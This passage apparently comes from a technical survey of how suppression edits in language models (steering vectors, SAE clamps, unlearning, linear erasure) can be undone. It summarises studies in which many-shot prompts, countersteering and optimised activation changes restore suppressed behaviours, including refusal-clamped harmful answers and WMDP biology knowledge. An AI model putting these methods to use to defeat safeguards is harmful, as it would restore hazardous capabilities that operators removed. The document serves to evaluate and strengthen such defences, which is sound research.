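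If a gate controls the edit, the edit's contribution also varies, because examples could switch it on by making the topic more obvious or keep it off by making the topic less obvious.

### Two hundred examples against a steering vector

Wu and colleagues tested many-shot prompts on Gemma-3-12B, using the 20 rules from their override experiment about the form of a reply. Each prompt contained up to 200 questions with answers that showed the forbidden behaviour, followed by a new question that asked for the same behaviour and told the model to disregard other instructions. The researchers subtracted their steering vector only from the last 100 tokens of the prompt and from the reply. Nearly all the examples were therefore processed unedited, and attention could carry information from them to the reply.

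As the number of examples grew, steering suppressed the behaviour much better than a system prompt placed before the user's text, and about as well as one placed after it. Adding more examples did not make the replies less fluent or less relevant.

The success of the later system prompt is surprising because it had failed against the override without examples, scoring only 0.171 out of 2 on the same model, less than half the earlier system prompt's score. Its position may be one reason for the change, since it comes after all the examples and right before the reply. Some of the system prompts also contained their own examples, in which the answers followed the operator's rule. In the additive equation, these would count as evidence against the forbidden behaviour.

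Placing the instruction last can reveal to the user what the operator is trying to suppress. In one example, Gemma-3-27B restated the operator's instruction before answering.

The equation implies that enough examples will overcome any fixed subtraction, but 200 may be too few, which would explain why steering succeeded against them. With the values used earlier (b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5), 200 examples supply evidence of about 14, so a suppression that subtracted more than 10 would still keep the behaviour below 50%. Wu and colleagues used the steering strengths that had worked best on these rules without an attack, and those may have been high enough.

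The equation can also include the earlier system prompt as a negative term in the log odds. If that term were fixed, the system prompt would have a crossover, as steering does, and steering would be more effective if it lowered the log odds more. The system prompt's effect may also have shrunk as more examples separated it from the reply.

The experiment is consistent with the equation but hardly tests it. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the crossover at several steering strengths, check whether it moved as predicted, and score the forbidden behaviour separately from fluency and relevance.

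### Restoring a disposition and restoring a fact

A model can adopt a persona or follow a rule about form, and examples make it more likely to do so. Examples can also encourage a model to answer a question about a suppressed fact, but the fact itself has to come from either the weights or the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues note that steering can't change a model's belief in a concept that the model doesn't represent.

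The evidence on facts comes from models changed by unlearning, not by editing activations. Chen and colleagues audited models trained to forget famous people. Before each test question, they put several questions and answers about the forgotten person. They also tried a role-play prompt that told the model to obey every request but contained no examples. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it contained.

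| Model, subject and unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | With examples | With role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, famous people, trained to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3-8B, famous people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.024 | 0.157 |
| Llama-2-7B, Harry Potter, trained on replaced names | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| Llama-2-7B, invented authors, trained to refuse | 0.732 | 0.212 | 0.281 | 0.243 |

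In the first row, examples returned the score to its original level. The role-play prompt did the same without giving the model any facts about the person, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Training had changed how readily the model answered, and either prompt could reverse that change. The Harry Potter model showed the same pattern but recovered only partially.

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the correct answers less likely, produced the opposite result: the score fell almost to zero when examples were added. Chen and colleagues found that this method can damage a model so badly that it outputs repeated letters. A model in that state may be unable to use examples at all, so its low score is not good evidence that the facts are gone.

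Refusal training does not always leave knowledge easy to recover. In the test with invented authors, the model had learned to refuse, as in the first row, but neither prompt recovered much. Chen and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked better here because it could train on the exact material that had taught the model about these authors. Developers rarely have the exact material behind facts that a model learned during pretraining.

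Studies using hazard-related questions have produced conflicting results. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two weight-changing methods, RMU and LLMU, and found that adding five examples to the prompt or simply rewording the question could raise accuracy more than tenfold. An increase that large requires a starting accuracy below 10%, while random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%. Part of the increase could therefore come from the model returning to ordinary guessing.

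*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that putting five examples in the prompt did not help recover suppressed knowledge. It tested RMU and another weight-changing method, ELM. The examples came from the WMDP biology questions but did not overlap with the test questions, which reduced the risk of re-teaching the answers. However, adding Hindi filler text to the questions raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Llama-3-8B from 32.5% to 54.7%. The model had evidently kept much of the knowledge that the five examples failed to recover.

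More recently, Peleg and colleagues gave five examples to models that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Across five unlearning methods, the number of correct answers out of 25 changed by between −3 and +2. These small changes are not strong evidence of resistance, because the unmodified models also gained only one answer on average. Before unlearning, the models' answers overlapped with the reference answers by just 6% to 15%, so there was little measurable knowledge to lose or recover. The link that Peleg and colleagues found between scattered activations and recovery from examples is also less certain, because it rests on differences of a few answers.

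For comparison, *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter model that never learned material beyond the fifth grade of US schools because its training data stopped there. When the researchers gave it worked solutions to new mathematics problems as examples, its answers became shorter and more like the examples, but it improved only modestly on problems within its grade range and not at all on harder ones. Mathematical reasoning is harder to convey in a prompt than a fact, which a user can simply state.

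Who can use this attack depends on what was suppressed. Anyone can write examples of a persona, or of a model answering questions instead of refusing. But a user who wants suppressed facts about a hazardous topic may need to know some of them already to write relevant examples, and examples that state the missing facts would only re-teach the model those facts.

The failures with unlearned models may make suppression look stronger than it is. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged, so examples may restore a suppressed concept more easily than an unlearned one. But a clamp that disrupts the whole computation could leave the model unable to use the examples, like the model damaged by gradient ascent. To tell these cases apart, a tester can check whether the suppressed model still learns an unrelated task from examples.

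## Countersteering: adding the concept back

Countersteering changes a model's activations to cancel or get round a steering intervention. Against suppression, the simplest version adds the concept direction back.

Users can reword a prompt or add examples through an ordinary text box, but countersteering requires access to the model's activations. Anyone with the model's weights has that access, as do users of services that offer steering controls. People with the weights can turn off an edit that is applied while the model runs, so countersteering is more useful to them when the edit is built into the weights, as with unlearning. Researchers also use countersteering to find out what remains of a concept after an edit.

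### Steering controls offered to users

Neuronpedia is a public website for studying the internals of language models. Its guide, *Steering*, describes a slider for each SAE feature that adds the feature at positive strengths and removes it at negative ones. Signed-in users can also supply their own vectors. The service can add a vector, multiply the activation's component along it by a chosen number, or cap that component. Multiplying by zero is the same as projection. Users can also steer from their own programs, at up to 240 requests an hour.

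In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed open-weight models including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although users can steer only those that the site has set up to run. Anyone could download these models and steer them at home, so by using the site, users mainly avoid having to supply the hardware and write the code. People with a model's weights can steer it even if it is very large. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes steering Kimi K2 Thinking in real time as it reasons.

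Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used to sell steering as a service. To limit misuse, it removed features associated with dangerous content from the menu, filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs, and let safety researchers request access to the removed features. In February 2026, Goodfire announced in a notice on *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API.

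Removing a feature from the menu restricts only users who must choose from it. If a service accepts uploaded vectors and runs a public model, users can compute the missing direction themselves from texts with and without the concept. To suppress a concept on such a service, an operator therefore needs an edit that still works after users make their own changes.

### What adding the direction back restores

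Take the activation h = (3, 4) again, with the concept along the first axis, u = (1, 0). Subtracting 5 gives (−2, 4), and adding 5 restores (3, 4) exactly. At a single point in the computation, the order makes no difference:

(h + 5u) − 5u = (h − 5u) + 5u = h

This works for every input because subtraction moves all activations by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them.

Projection erases the differences between activations along the concept direction u. Where u is the first axis, it turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), whatever the user added along u beforehand. Adding 3 along u afterwards restores (3, 4), but another activation, (1, 2), becomes (3, 2) after the same projection and addition. A fixed vector can only give both activations the same amount of the concept.

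| Operator's edit | User's change | (3, 4) ends as | (1, 2) ends as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of 5 | Add 5 before or after | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Projection | Add any amount before | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Projection | Add 3 after | (3, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Cap at 1 | Add 2 after | (3, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Cap at 1 | Subtract 10 before, add 10 after | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |

The last row shows a weakness of conditional edits. Subtracting 10 takes the concept component below the cap, so the edit does nothing, and adding 10 afterwards restores the original activation. A gate that uses the activations has the same weakness if the user can change them both before and after the gate, but one that uses a separate encoder on the user's text does not.

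A user may not need to restore the concept exactly. Adding the same amount of it on every input may be enough for a theme or a writing style, but this is less likely to work if the model uses the amount of the concept to choose between answers.

The layer matters too. Suppose the operator subtracts 5u from an activation x, the next layer adds its output f, and only then does the user add 5u. The result is

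(x − 5u) + f(x − 5u) + 5u = x + f(x − 5u)

The original model would have produced x + f(x). If the layer adds (0, 2) when the concept component is positive and nothing otherwise, the original model turns (3, 4) into (3, 6), while the countersteered model ends at (3, 4). Countersteering restores the concept component but not the (0, 2) that the layer would have added because of it. The user also has to cancel the edit at every token where it acted, because attention passes information between tokens.

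Projecting the activations at every layer is equivalent to writing the projection into the weights only as long as nobody else changes the activations. If a user adds a vector along u, the operator's next projection removes it, although any layer that reads the activation before then can still respond to it. Editing the weights gives less protection. The edited matrices can no longer write along u, but nothing erases a vector the user adds there, so it stays in the residual stream through all the later layers.

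### Countersteering tested on added concepts

Castillo and colleagues measured how well countersteering works in real models, again with the roles reversed, so the operator had added a concept and the attacker tried to remove it. The attacker subtracted a concept direction from the residual stream about three-quarters of the way through each model. The researchers computed each model's direction both by difference of means and by training a linear classifier (a probe) to detect the concept.

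The same subtraction can be huge in one model and negligible in another. At the attacked layer, the typical activation had a length of 13 in SmolLM3-3B and about 7,400 in MANCELLE-3B, the model with a separate control channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore scaled each subtraction to the length of the model's own activations, and increased it to twice that length. At that size, the subtraction removed most of the concept under every steering method, but it also removed nearly all of the replies' fluency. It is more useful to compare how much of the concept score an attacker could remove while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency.

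| How the operator added the concept | Removed along difference of means | Removed along probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Control channel, units from examples | 39% | 15% |
| Control channel, units from a description | 23% | 15% |
| Difference-of-means vector, three other models | 51–65% | 24–46% |
| Fine-tuning for each concept, three other models | 35–43% | 21–31% |
| Prompt, three other models | 10–16% | 7–17% |

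Countersteering weakened the control channel about as much as it weakened ordinary methods, although the channel had withstood nearly all the typed attacks. The 39% estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 17% to 46%. The control signal still acts through the residual stream, which this attacker can write to directly.

Prompts showed the opposite pattern, which means that a defence that withstands one kind of access can be the weakest against another. The trained attacker had broken nearly all the concepts that a prompt added to Qwen's replies, but countersteering removed at most 11% of that model's concept score. One likely reason is that the instruction stays in the context, where every layer can attend to it again for each new token.

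The difference-of-means results agree with the algebra. When the attack subtracted the direction that the operator had added, most of the concept disappeared and the replies became more fluent, as expected if the attack was undoing the edit.

Castillo and colleagues also used the channel to steer the model away from a concept, in tests without an attacker. Reversing the signal that adds the concept worked better than building a separate signal for its absence. Describing the absence in words steered the model towards the concept, because the system that converts descriptions into units responded to the concept itself rather than its absence.

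None of these tests shows how easily an attacker could restore a suppressed concept. Adding a strong vector for a theme may also put that theme into the reply even if it doesn't cancel the suppression. Questions with known answers give clearer evidence if the vector doesn't contain the answers.

### Steering vectors that recover answers

Goodfire describes feature steering as using only what a model already contains. This description fits a feature chosen from an existing list, but not a vector optimised to produce a particular answer. The soft-token experiments showed how much text an optimised vector can carry. Countersteering can therefore either recover an answer or re-teach it, depending on how the attacker made the vector.

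An early method, from *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024), built a separate vector for each question without using the answer. The vector was the activation for the original question minus the average activation for several versions with the revealing names replaced. Peleg and colleagues later used the same difference to look for suppressed knowledge. The method added a multiple of this vector to the activation while the model generated the first token of its answer. This strengthens whatever the original name contributes, so it can help only if the model still associates the name with the answer.

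One test of countersteering used a version of Llama-2 that had been trained to forget Harry Potter. For each of 62 questions, the researchers sampled 2,000 answers and used the frequency of the most common words to predict which answers were correct. The AUC of these predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. So an attacker who didn't know the answer could often identify it. But the unlearned model was already leaking answers before the attack, and steering made the correct ones easier to pick out.

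The method failed on narrower facts. On 40 questions about two of TOFU's invented authors, steering did not make correct answers more frequent, and for some questions it made them less frequent. On single facts that researchers had overwritten in GPT2-XL, steering weakened the false replacement but did not bring back the correct answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model has many routes from Harry Potter to his best friend, through plots, places and other characters, but perhaps only one from an invented author to a birthplace. The three experiments also used different models and unlearning methods, so the breadth of the subject may not fully explain the difference in results.

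Peleg and colleagues included this attack in their 2026 tests of unlearning, and only gradient ascent consistently kept the attack's results close to chance. This doesn't show that gradient ascent removed the knowledge, because in Llama-3-8B it cut the overlap with the correct answers to zero but left the scatter of the activations almost as it was before unlearning.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, recovered facts about TOFU authors by aiming at the suppression instead of the subject. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B about the invented authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about a few of them. To find the direction of this change, they made a second unlearned model that forgot different authors. They compared its activations with those of the model before unlearning, on the same English questions, and obtained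 one vector g for each layer. In the first unlearned model, they then applied

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

at three consecutive layers, where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and α is the strength. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size had a much smaller effect. Although the vectors came from English questions, they also restored some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

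The vectors can't have re-taught the model the forgotten facts, because Xiang and colleagues built them without using those facts and applied them to every question. The facts must still have been in the weights. The percentages are upper bounds, however, because the researchers chose the vectors' strength on the same questions they used to measure recovery. An attacker needs the model from before unlearning to compute g, and someone who has that model can ask it directly. The method is therefore more useful for testing an unlearning procedure than for attacking a released model.

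The same comparison would be even more effective against suppression by a fixed vector. In that case, edited and unedited activations at the edited layer differ by the operator's vector on every question, so subtracting it fully restores the unedited activations. After unlearning, the difference varies from question to question, so an average can cancel only the part that the questions share. This may be why recovery in Qwen stopped at about half.

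### Models that correct themselves under steering

A model can also overcome steering without any attack on its activations. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues observed this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) when they steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability while the steering was still on.

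The researchers used 38 requests for explanations and boosted one unrelated SAE feature on every token of the reply. They adjusted the strength for each feature until the first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all responses. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

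When the prompt also told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate of successful correction rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction made the model restart more often (31.7%, up from 7.4%), but about half of the restarts succeeded either way.

Much of the effect seems to come from the text the model has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and those restarts nearly always succeeded. Off-topic words alone can therefore prompt a restart, even if the model has no ability to detect steering.

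It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still on, the text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers instead gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model. Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing comparable random features did not reduce them.

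These results are only suggestive for suppression, because every test added an irrelevant topic. The added topic fills the reply with out-of-place words that can prompt the model to restart. A suppressed concept may leave only an omission, a plausible wrong answer or "I don't know", none of which looks off topic. Steering towards body positions also leaves the model's knowledge of probability available for a second attempt, whereas suppression interferes with the knowledge that a second attempt would need. If the effect also occurs under suppression, users could easily exploit it by typing a request for the model to check its reply.

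## Whether blocking some features blocks the behaviour

If clamping a set of SAE features stops a behaviour, the behaviour depends on those features, but maybe not on them alone. Cui and colleagues call a set of features a causal handle if changing the features changes the behaviour. They call it a complete bottleneck if no permitted change to the activations brings the behaviour back while the clamp is on. A safeguard needs something close to a complete bottleneck, but ordinary suppression tests can show only that a set of features is a causal handle.

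Suppose a model can name a virus when either of two features is active, and ordinary questions activate only one of them. Clamping that feature stops the model from naming the virus in response to ordinary questions. But the model can still name it when an input activates the other feature, and a test made up only of ordinary questions would not reveal this.

### Backup features and counterweights

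Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found backup features of this kind for refusal. They looked for SAE features that, when ablated (set to zero), made a model comply with harmful requests. Ablating the features they found made Llama-3.1-8B comply with about 70% of 861 requests and Gemma-2-2B with 33%. Ablating the same number of random active features never worked in Llama and worked on only five requests in Gemma.

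Of the features that mattered, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive before the ablation. Leaving these out of the ablation reduced the number of successes from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating the active features had switched on some of the inactive ones, which helped restore refusal.

Some of the features that switch on after ablation may not be backup detectors of harm. In Llama, most of them switched on at the marker that opens every text. The model reads from left to right, so its activation at that marker can't depend on the request that follows. Features that switch on there are responding to the ablation itself.

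*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating a whole attention layer can also cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose an early component adds 10 to the score of a possible next token, and a later component responds by subtracting 7. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

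Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is already at work before any ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true, then weakened or reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. For each later component, they measured its contribution E to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

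E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is fully reversed. The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, a counterweight with an own of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −1 when the signal is normal, 0.5 when it no longer separates true from false, and 2 when it is fully reversed.

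Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate values of λ that the researchers had left out of the fit. If suppressed concepts behave the same way, the counterweights would respond more strongly to a stronger edit, up to a point. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off once the signal was more than fully reversed. They studied only one task, with a one-word answer.

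This compensation happens without an attacker, so an operator's ordinary test results already reflect it. It matters for recovery because it shows that parts of the model outside the edited features can support the same behaviour.

An SAE clamp can also miss parts of a concept that lie in other features or in the reconstruction residual. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found this residual to be highly predictable and attributed part of it to features missing from the SAE. Enlarging the SAE may not eliminate the residual, because earlier measurements suggest that it shrinks only to a fixed level.

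### Searching for another route with the clamp on

Cui and colleagues look for such routes with a test they call post-intervention recovery. With the clamp on, they add a change δ of limited size to the clamped activation:

h_recovered = h_clamped + δ

A search adjusts δ for each input until the original behaviour returns. Without further limits, the search could simply push the clamped features back, as in countersteering. The researchers therefore also require

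a_j · δ = 0 for every clamped feature j

where a_j is the direction from which the SAE's encoder computes feature j. A change at right angles to a_j doesn't alter the value of that feature. If a_j is (1, 0) and the search proposes a change of (2, 3), the rule reduces it to (0, 3).

In the main refusal test, the clamped features lie at several layers, so a change at one layer can affect features at later ones. At each step, the search estimates which directions would move any clamped feature and avoids them. The estimate is exact only for very small changes, so the features can still drift a little.

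Cui and colleagues ran the test in four settings and counted only valid flips, where the clamp had actually stopped the behaviour.

| Setting | What the clamp stopped | Recovered | Effect on the clamped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic probes | A classifier detecting a topic from the activations | 74.9% on average | Reactivation score of 0.002 |
| WMDP biology | Choosing the correct option | 90 of 91 | No measured movement |
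| Name completion | Choosing the right one of two names | 37 of 37 | 1.6% reactivated |
| Refusal | Answering harmful requests | 23 of 24 | Moved by 13% of their clamped size |

Forbidding the search from moving the clamped features reduced recovery only slightly. Without this rule, recovery was 81.9% on the topic probes, 91 of 91 on WMDP and 37 of 37 on name completion.

The probe result is the weakest evidence of the four. A linear classifier reads one direction in the activations, so a large enough push along that direction can change its classification. The rule can prevent this only if the direction lies entirely within the span of the directions that the clamped features read. The WMDP and name tests are stronger evidence because the changed activation has to pass through the rest of the model and produce the right choice.

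In the refusal test, the clamp held refusal features at a high value in Gemma-2B, so recovery meant that the model answered again. It recovered in 23 of 24 cases if any reply that didn't open with a refusal or safety warning counts, but only 15 replies (63%) resembled the original answer. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that 63% runs from 43% to 79%. On a second set of harmful requests, the refusal disappeared in all 43 valid cases, and 19 of the replies resembled the original. Manual checks of the replies were still pending.

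Clamping more features did not stop the recoveries. With 20 features clamped at one layer, 42 of 45 cases lost their refusal and 31 resembled the original answer. With 61 clamped, all 64 cases lost their refusal, but only 8 resembled the original. Cui and colleagues attribute that fall to damage from the broader clamp. An operator might still count the fall as protection, since a garbled reply helps a user little, but the same clamp could also spoil harmless answers.

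### The reconstruction residual as a route

Cui and colleagues split each successful change into parts and added the parts back separately, with the clamp still on, to find out which parts produced the recovered answers. They did this only for refusal.

| Part of the change added back | No longer refused | Resembled the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole change | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Part the SAE does not reproduce | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
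| Changes in other SAE features | 2 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Changes in the clamped features | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Almost all of the effect came from the part that the SAE does not reproduce. Cui and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction residual retains enough information to produce the behaviour. The experiment shows that a change outside the SAE's features can restore an answer. But because the search made that change, the experiment doesn't show that the original activation's residual already held the answer. To test that, researchers could replace the original residual with one from an unrelated prompt and see whether recovery becomes harder.

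Some of this part may also come from partly undoing the clamp. An SAE computes a feature along one direction, a, but writes it back along another, d, and the rule forbids only changes along a. Suppose a is (0.8, 0.6), d is (1, 0), and the clamp has shifted the activation by −5 along d. Undoing the clamp would take a change of (5, 0). The rule removes the part along a and leaves (1.8, −2.4). This remaining change doesn't affect the feature, but it reverses 36% of the clamp's shift along d, and the analysis would assign it to the residual. Repeating the search with changes along d also forbidden would show how much of the recovery depends on this.

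### Whether the search finds the answer or writes it

In every setting, the search is optimized toward a known answer, such as the unclamped model's reply in the refusal test. Because the search fits a separate change to each example, it may teach the model the answer again instead of recovering it, as the soft tokens of Chen and colleagues could. Cui and colleagues keep their changes small, at about 5% of the activations' size in the second refusal test, but even a small change could supply the one bit of information needed to choose between two names.

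If a fitted change can force almost any output, hardly any set of features could pass the test for a complete bottleneck, so we would learn little about a particular clamp from its failure.

The size of the change needed may be more informative than whether the search succeeds. On six WMDP flips, Cui and colleagues recovered none with a small change, four with a medium one, and all six with a change twice as large as the medium one. If forcing a wrong option took a much larger change than restoring the correct one, that would suggest the clamped model still favoured the correct answer.

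Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* why a test of recovery also needs negative cases. They built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the features, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. They trained the networks to keep the output for B near zero, then tried two repairs on 100 networks. One restored a single constant in the output, and the other took the absolute value of the suppressed score.

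On inputs that contained B, the two repairs had almost the same error (0.223 and 0.229). But the absolute value also indicated B when only A was present. In distinguishing inputs with B from inputs without it, the restored constant had an AUC of 0.815, while the absolute value had 0.159, far worse than chance. Both repairs would have counted as recovery in a test that used only inputs containing B.

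For WMDP, the negative cases could be questions that the original model got wrong. The most conclusive control would probably combine these with a single shared change, fitted to half of the questions and applied unmodified to the other half. If that change restored far more correct answers than chance, and only on questions that the original model had answered correctly, the knowledge must have survived the clamp.

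A shared change could still work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a dormant direction. Such a route threatens a safeguard only if a user can activate it.

### Whether a prompt could have the same effect

Cui and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a jailbreak, because it requires access to the model's activations and gradients. A user who can only enter prompts would have to find one with the same effect.

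Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. Prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so they can be listed one by one, and each yields one set of activations. Activations can vary continuously, so the ones that prompts produce are isolated points. Adding a vector to one of these points almost surely gives a point that no prompt produces.

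Their experiments on three models with up to about one billion parameters agree with the proof. A method that can work out a prompt from its ordinary activations failed at the first token when the researchers gave it steered ones. In another test, they filled the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, an effect similar to that of the steering vector, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

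The proof offers an operator little protection because it covers only exact matches. It holds even for a steering vector so small that it changes no reply. A user needs only the suppressed answer, and many activations can lead to the same words. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can bring the model to a steered state.

A model that can be attacked through its internals can't necessarily be attacked through text. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with an attack that forces the first word of the reply. Both attacks worked on more than 90% of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B. Against a version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, forcing the first word never worked, while steering still worked on 91% of requests.

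Cui and colleagues' results therefore don't predict how often a user who can only type prompts would succeed. The team also tried soft tokens, which restored answers to harmful requests too but moved the clamped features much further. An attacker would have no reason to avoid this, so a search for typed prompts could also move those features. Running such a search on the clamped model would directly test the risk from text.

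### What linear erasure guarantees

Some edits come with a proof about what remains in the activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduces an edit that stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activation, as long as error is measured with a convex loss function, like those researchers normally use to train classifiers.

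*LEACE* proves that this guarantee, called linear guardedness, holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, the smallest edit that achieves this is

h′ = h − [rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (rᵀΣ⁻¹r)] r

Here r is the difference of means, μ is the average of all activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts, the formula becomes

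h′ = h − [u · (h − μ)] u

where u is r scaled to length one. This is a projection that sets the concept component to its average instead of zero, which avoids the unusual activations that plain projection can produce.

A concept can still be easy to detect when activations with and without it have the same average. Suppose activations with the concept are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and activations without it are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the concept is present exactly when the two numbers have the same sign, and a small MLP can compute that. Every layer of a transformer contains an MLP, so later layers may be able to use a concept that no linear classifier can find. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erasure against nonlinear classifiers for this reason.

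Even a linear final step can reveal the concept if it chooses among more than two classes, and a language model's final step chooses among many thousands of tokens. In the example, a linear classifier with four classes can tell which quadrant an activation lies in, which reveals whether the concept is present. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses a similar case to show that protection against two-class classifiers does not extend to those with more classes.

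The guarantee also applies only to text like that used to calculate the averages. A user's unusual prompt may come from a different distribution, where the averages differ again.

To cover a whole model, *LEACE* edits the layers in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. The paper uses this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model relied on the removed information, but it still predicted text much better than word frequencies alone would allow (2.90 bits). The test didn't try removing a narrow body of knowledge.

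*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear method and leave the rest of the activation intact, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in a form as hard to read as encrypted text. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions under which full protection is possible. Its method trains an autoencoder to rebuild the activation from a code and a separate label for the concept. If the autoencoder rebuilds the activation perfectly and the code is statistically independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from the code. In practice, training only approximates both conditions.

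These guarantees concern information already in the activations. They don't stop an attacker from adding a vector after the edit, so even perfect erasure could fail Cui and colleagues' test.

Erasure can also damage related concepts. In the small networks of Samanta and colleagues, A and B shared one axis, and using LEACE to hide B roughly doubled the error on A. If two concept directions have a cosine of ρ, a linear edit that removes one and fully preserves the other must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

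1 / √(1 − ρ²)

If a biology tutor represents virus reconstruction and vaccine production along nearly the same direction, a linear edit that fully removes the first must either weaken the second or greatly amplify other differences between activations. If the edit leaves the second intact, it amplifies some differences by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99.

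## Users who hold the weights

A user who runs a model on their own hardware can leave out any clamp, gate or subtracted vector and get the original model back exactly, so shipping these edits as code alongside the weights gives little protection.

To prevent this, the operator has to write the suppression into the weights before releasing them. Arditi and colleagues did this for projection, with exactly the same effect, and a fixed subtraction can become a constant that one layer adds to its output. An SAE clamp is harder to convert, because the size of its shift depends on the input in a way the model's existing matrices can't reproduce. The operator would have to add new parts to the model, which a user could remove, or train the model to imitate the clamp's effect.

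Suppression also works only if the unsuppressed weights stay private. Writing it into Llama-3.1-8B doesn't stop anyone who can download the original, so the approach is mainly useful to developers who suppress knowledge before a model's first release.

### Training the suppression into the model

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to keep the activations of chosen SAE features low on hazardous text. The finished model runs without the SAE, as does the one Wang and colleagues made with SSPU. *CRISP* appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

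CRISP starts with two collections of text. In the biology test, the target text consists of expert-level virology abstracts and the retain text covers general biology. For each SAE feature, the method calculates

count difference = (target tokens that activate the feature) − (retain tokens that activate it)

activation ratio = (sum of its values on target text) / (sum of its values on retain text)

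The method takes the features with the largest count differences, then keeps those whose ratio is above a threshold. The threshold removes common features that have large count differences but aren't specific to the topic. For example, suppose one feature is active on 5,000 target tokens and 4,000 retain tokens, and another on 900 and 100. The first has the larger difference (1,000 against 800), but if both features have the same value whenever they are active, their ratios are 1.25 and 9, so a threshold of 3 would keep only the second.

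The method then fine-tunes the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training minimises

loss = αU + βR + γC

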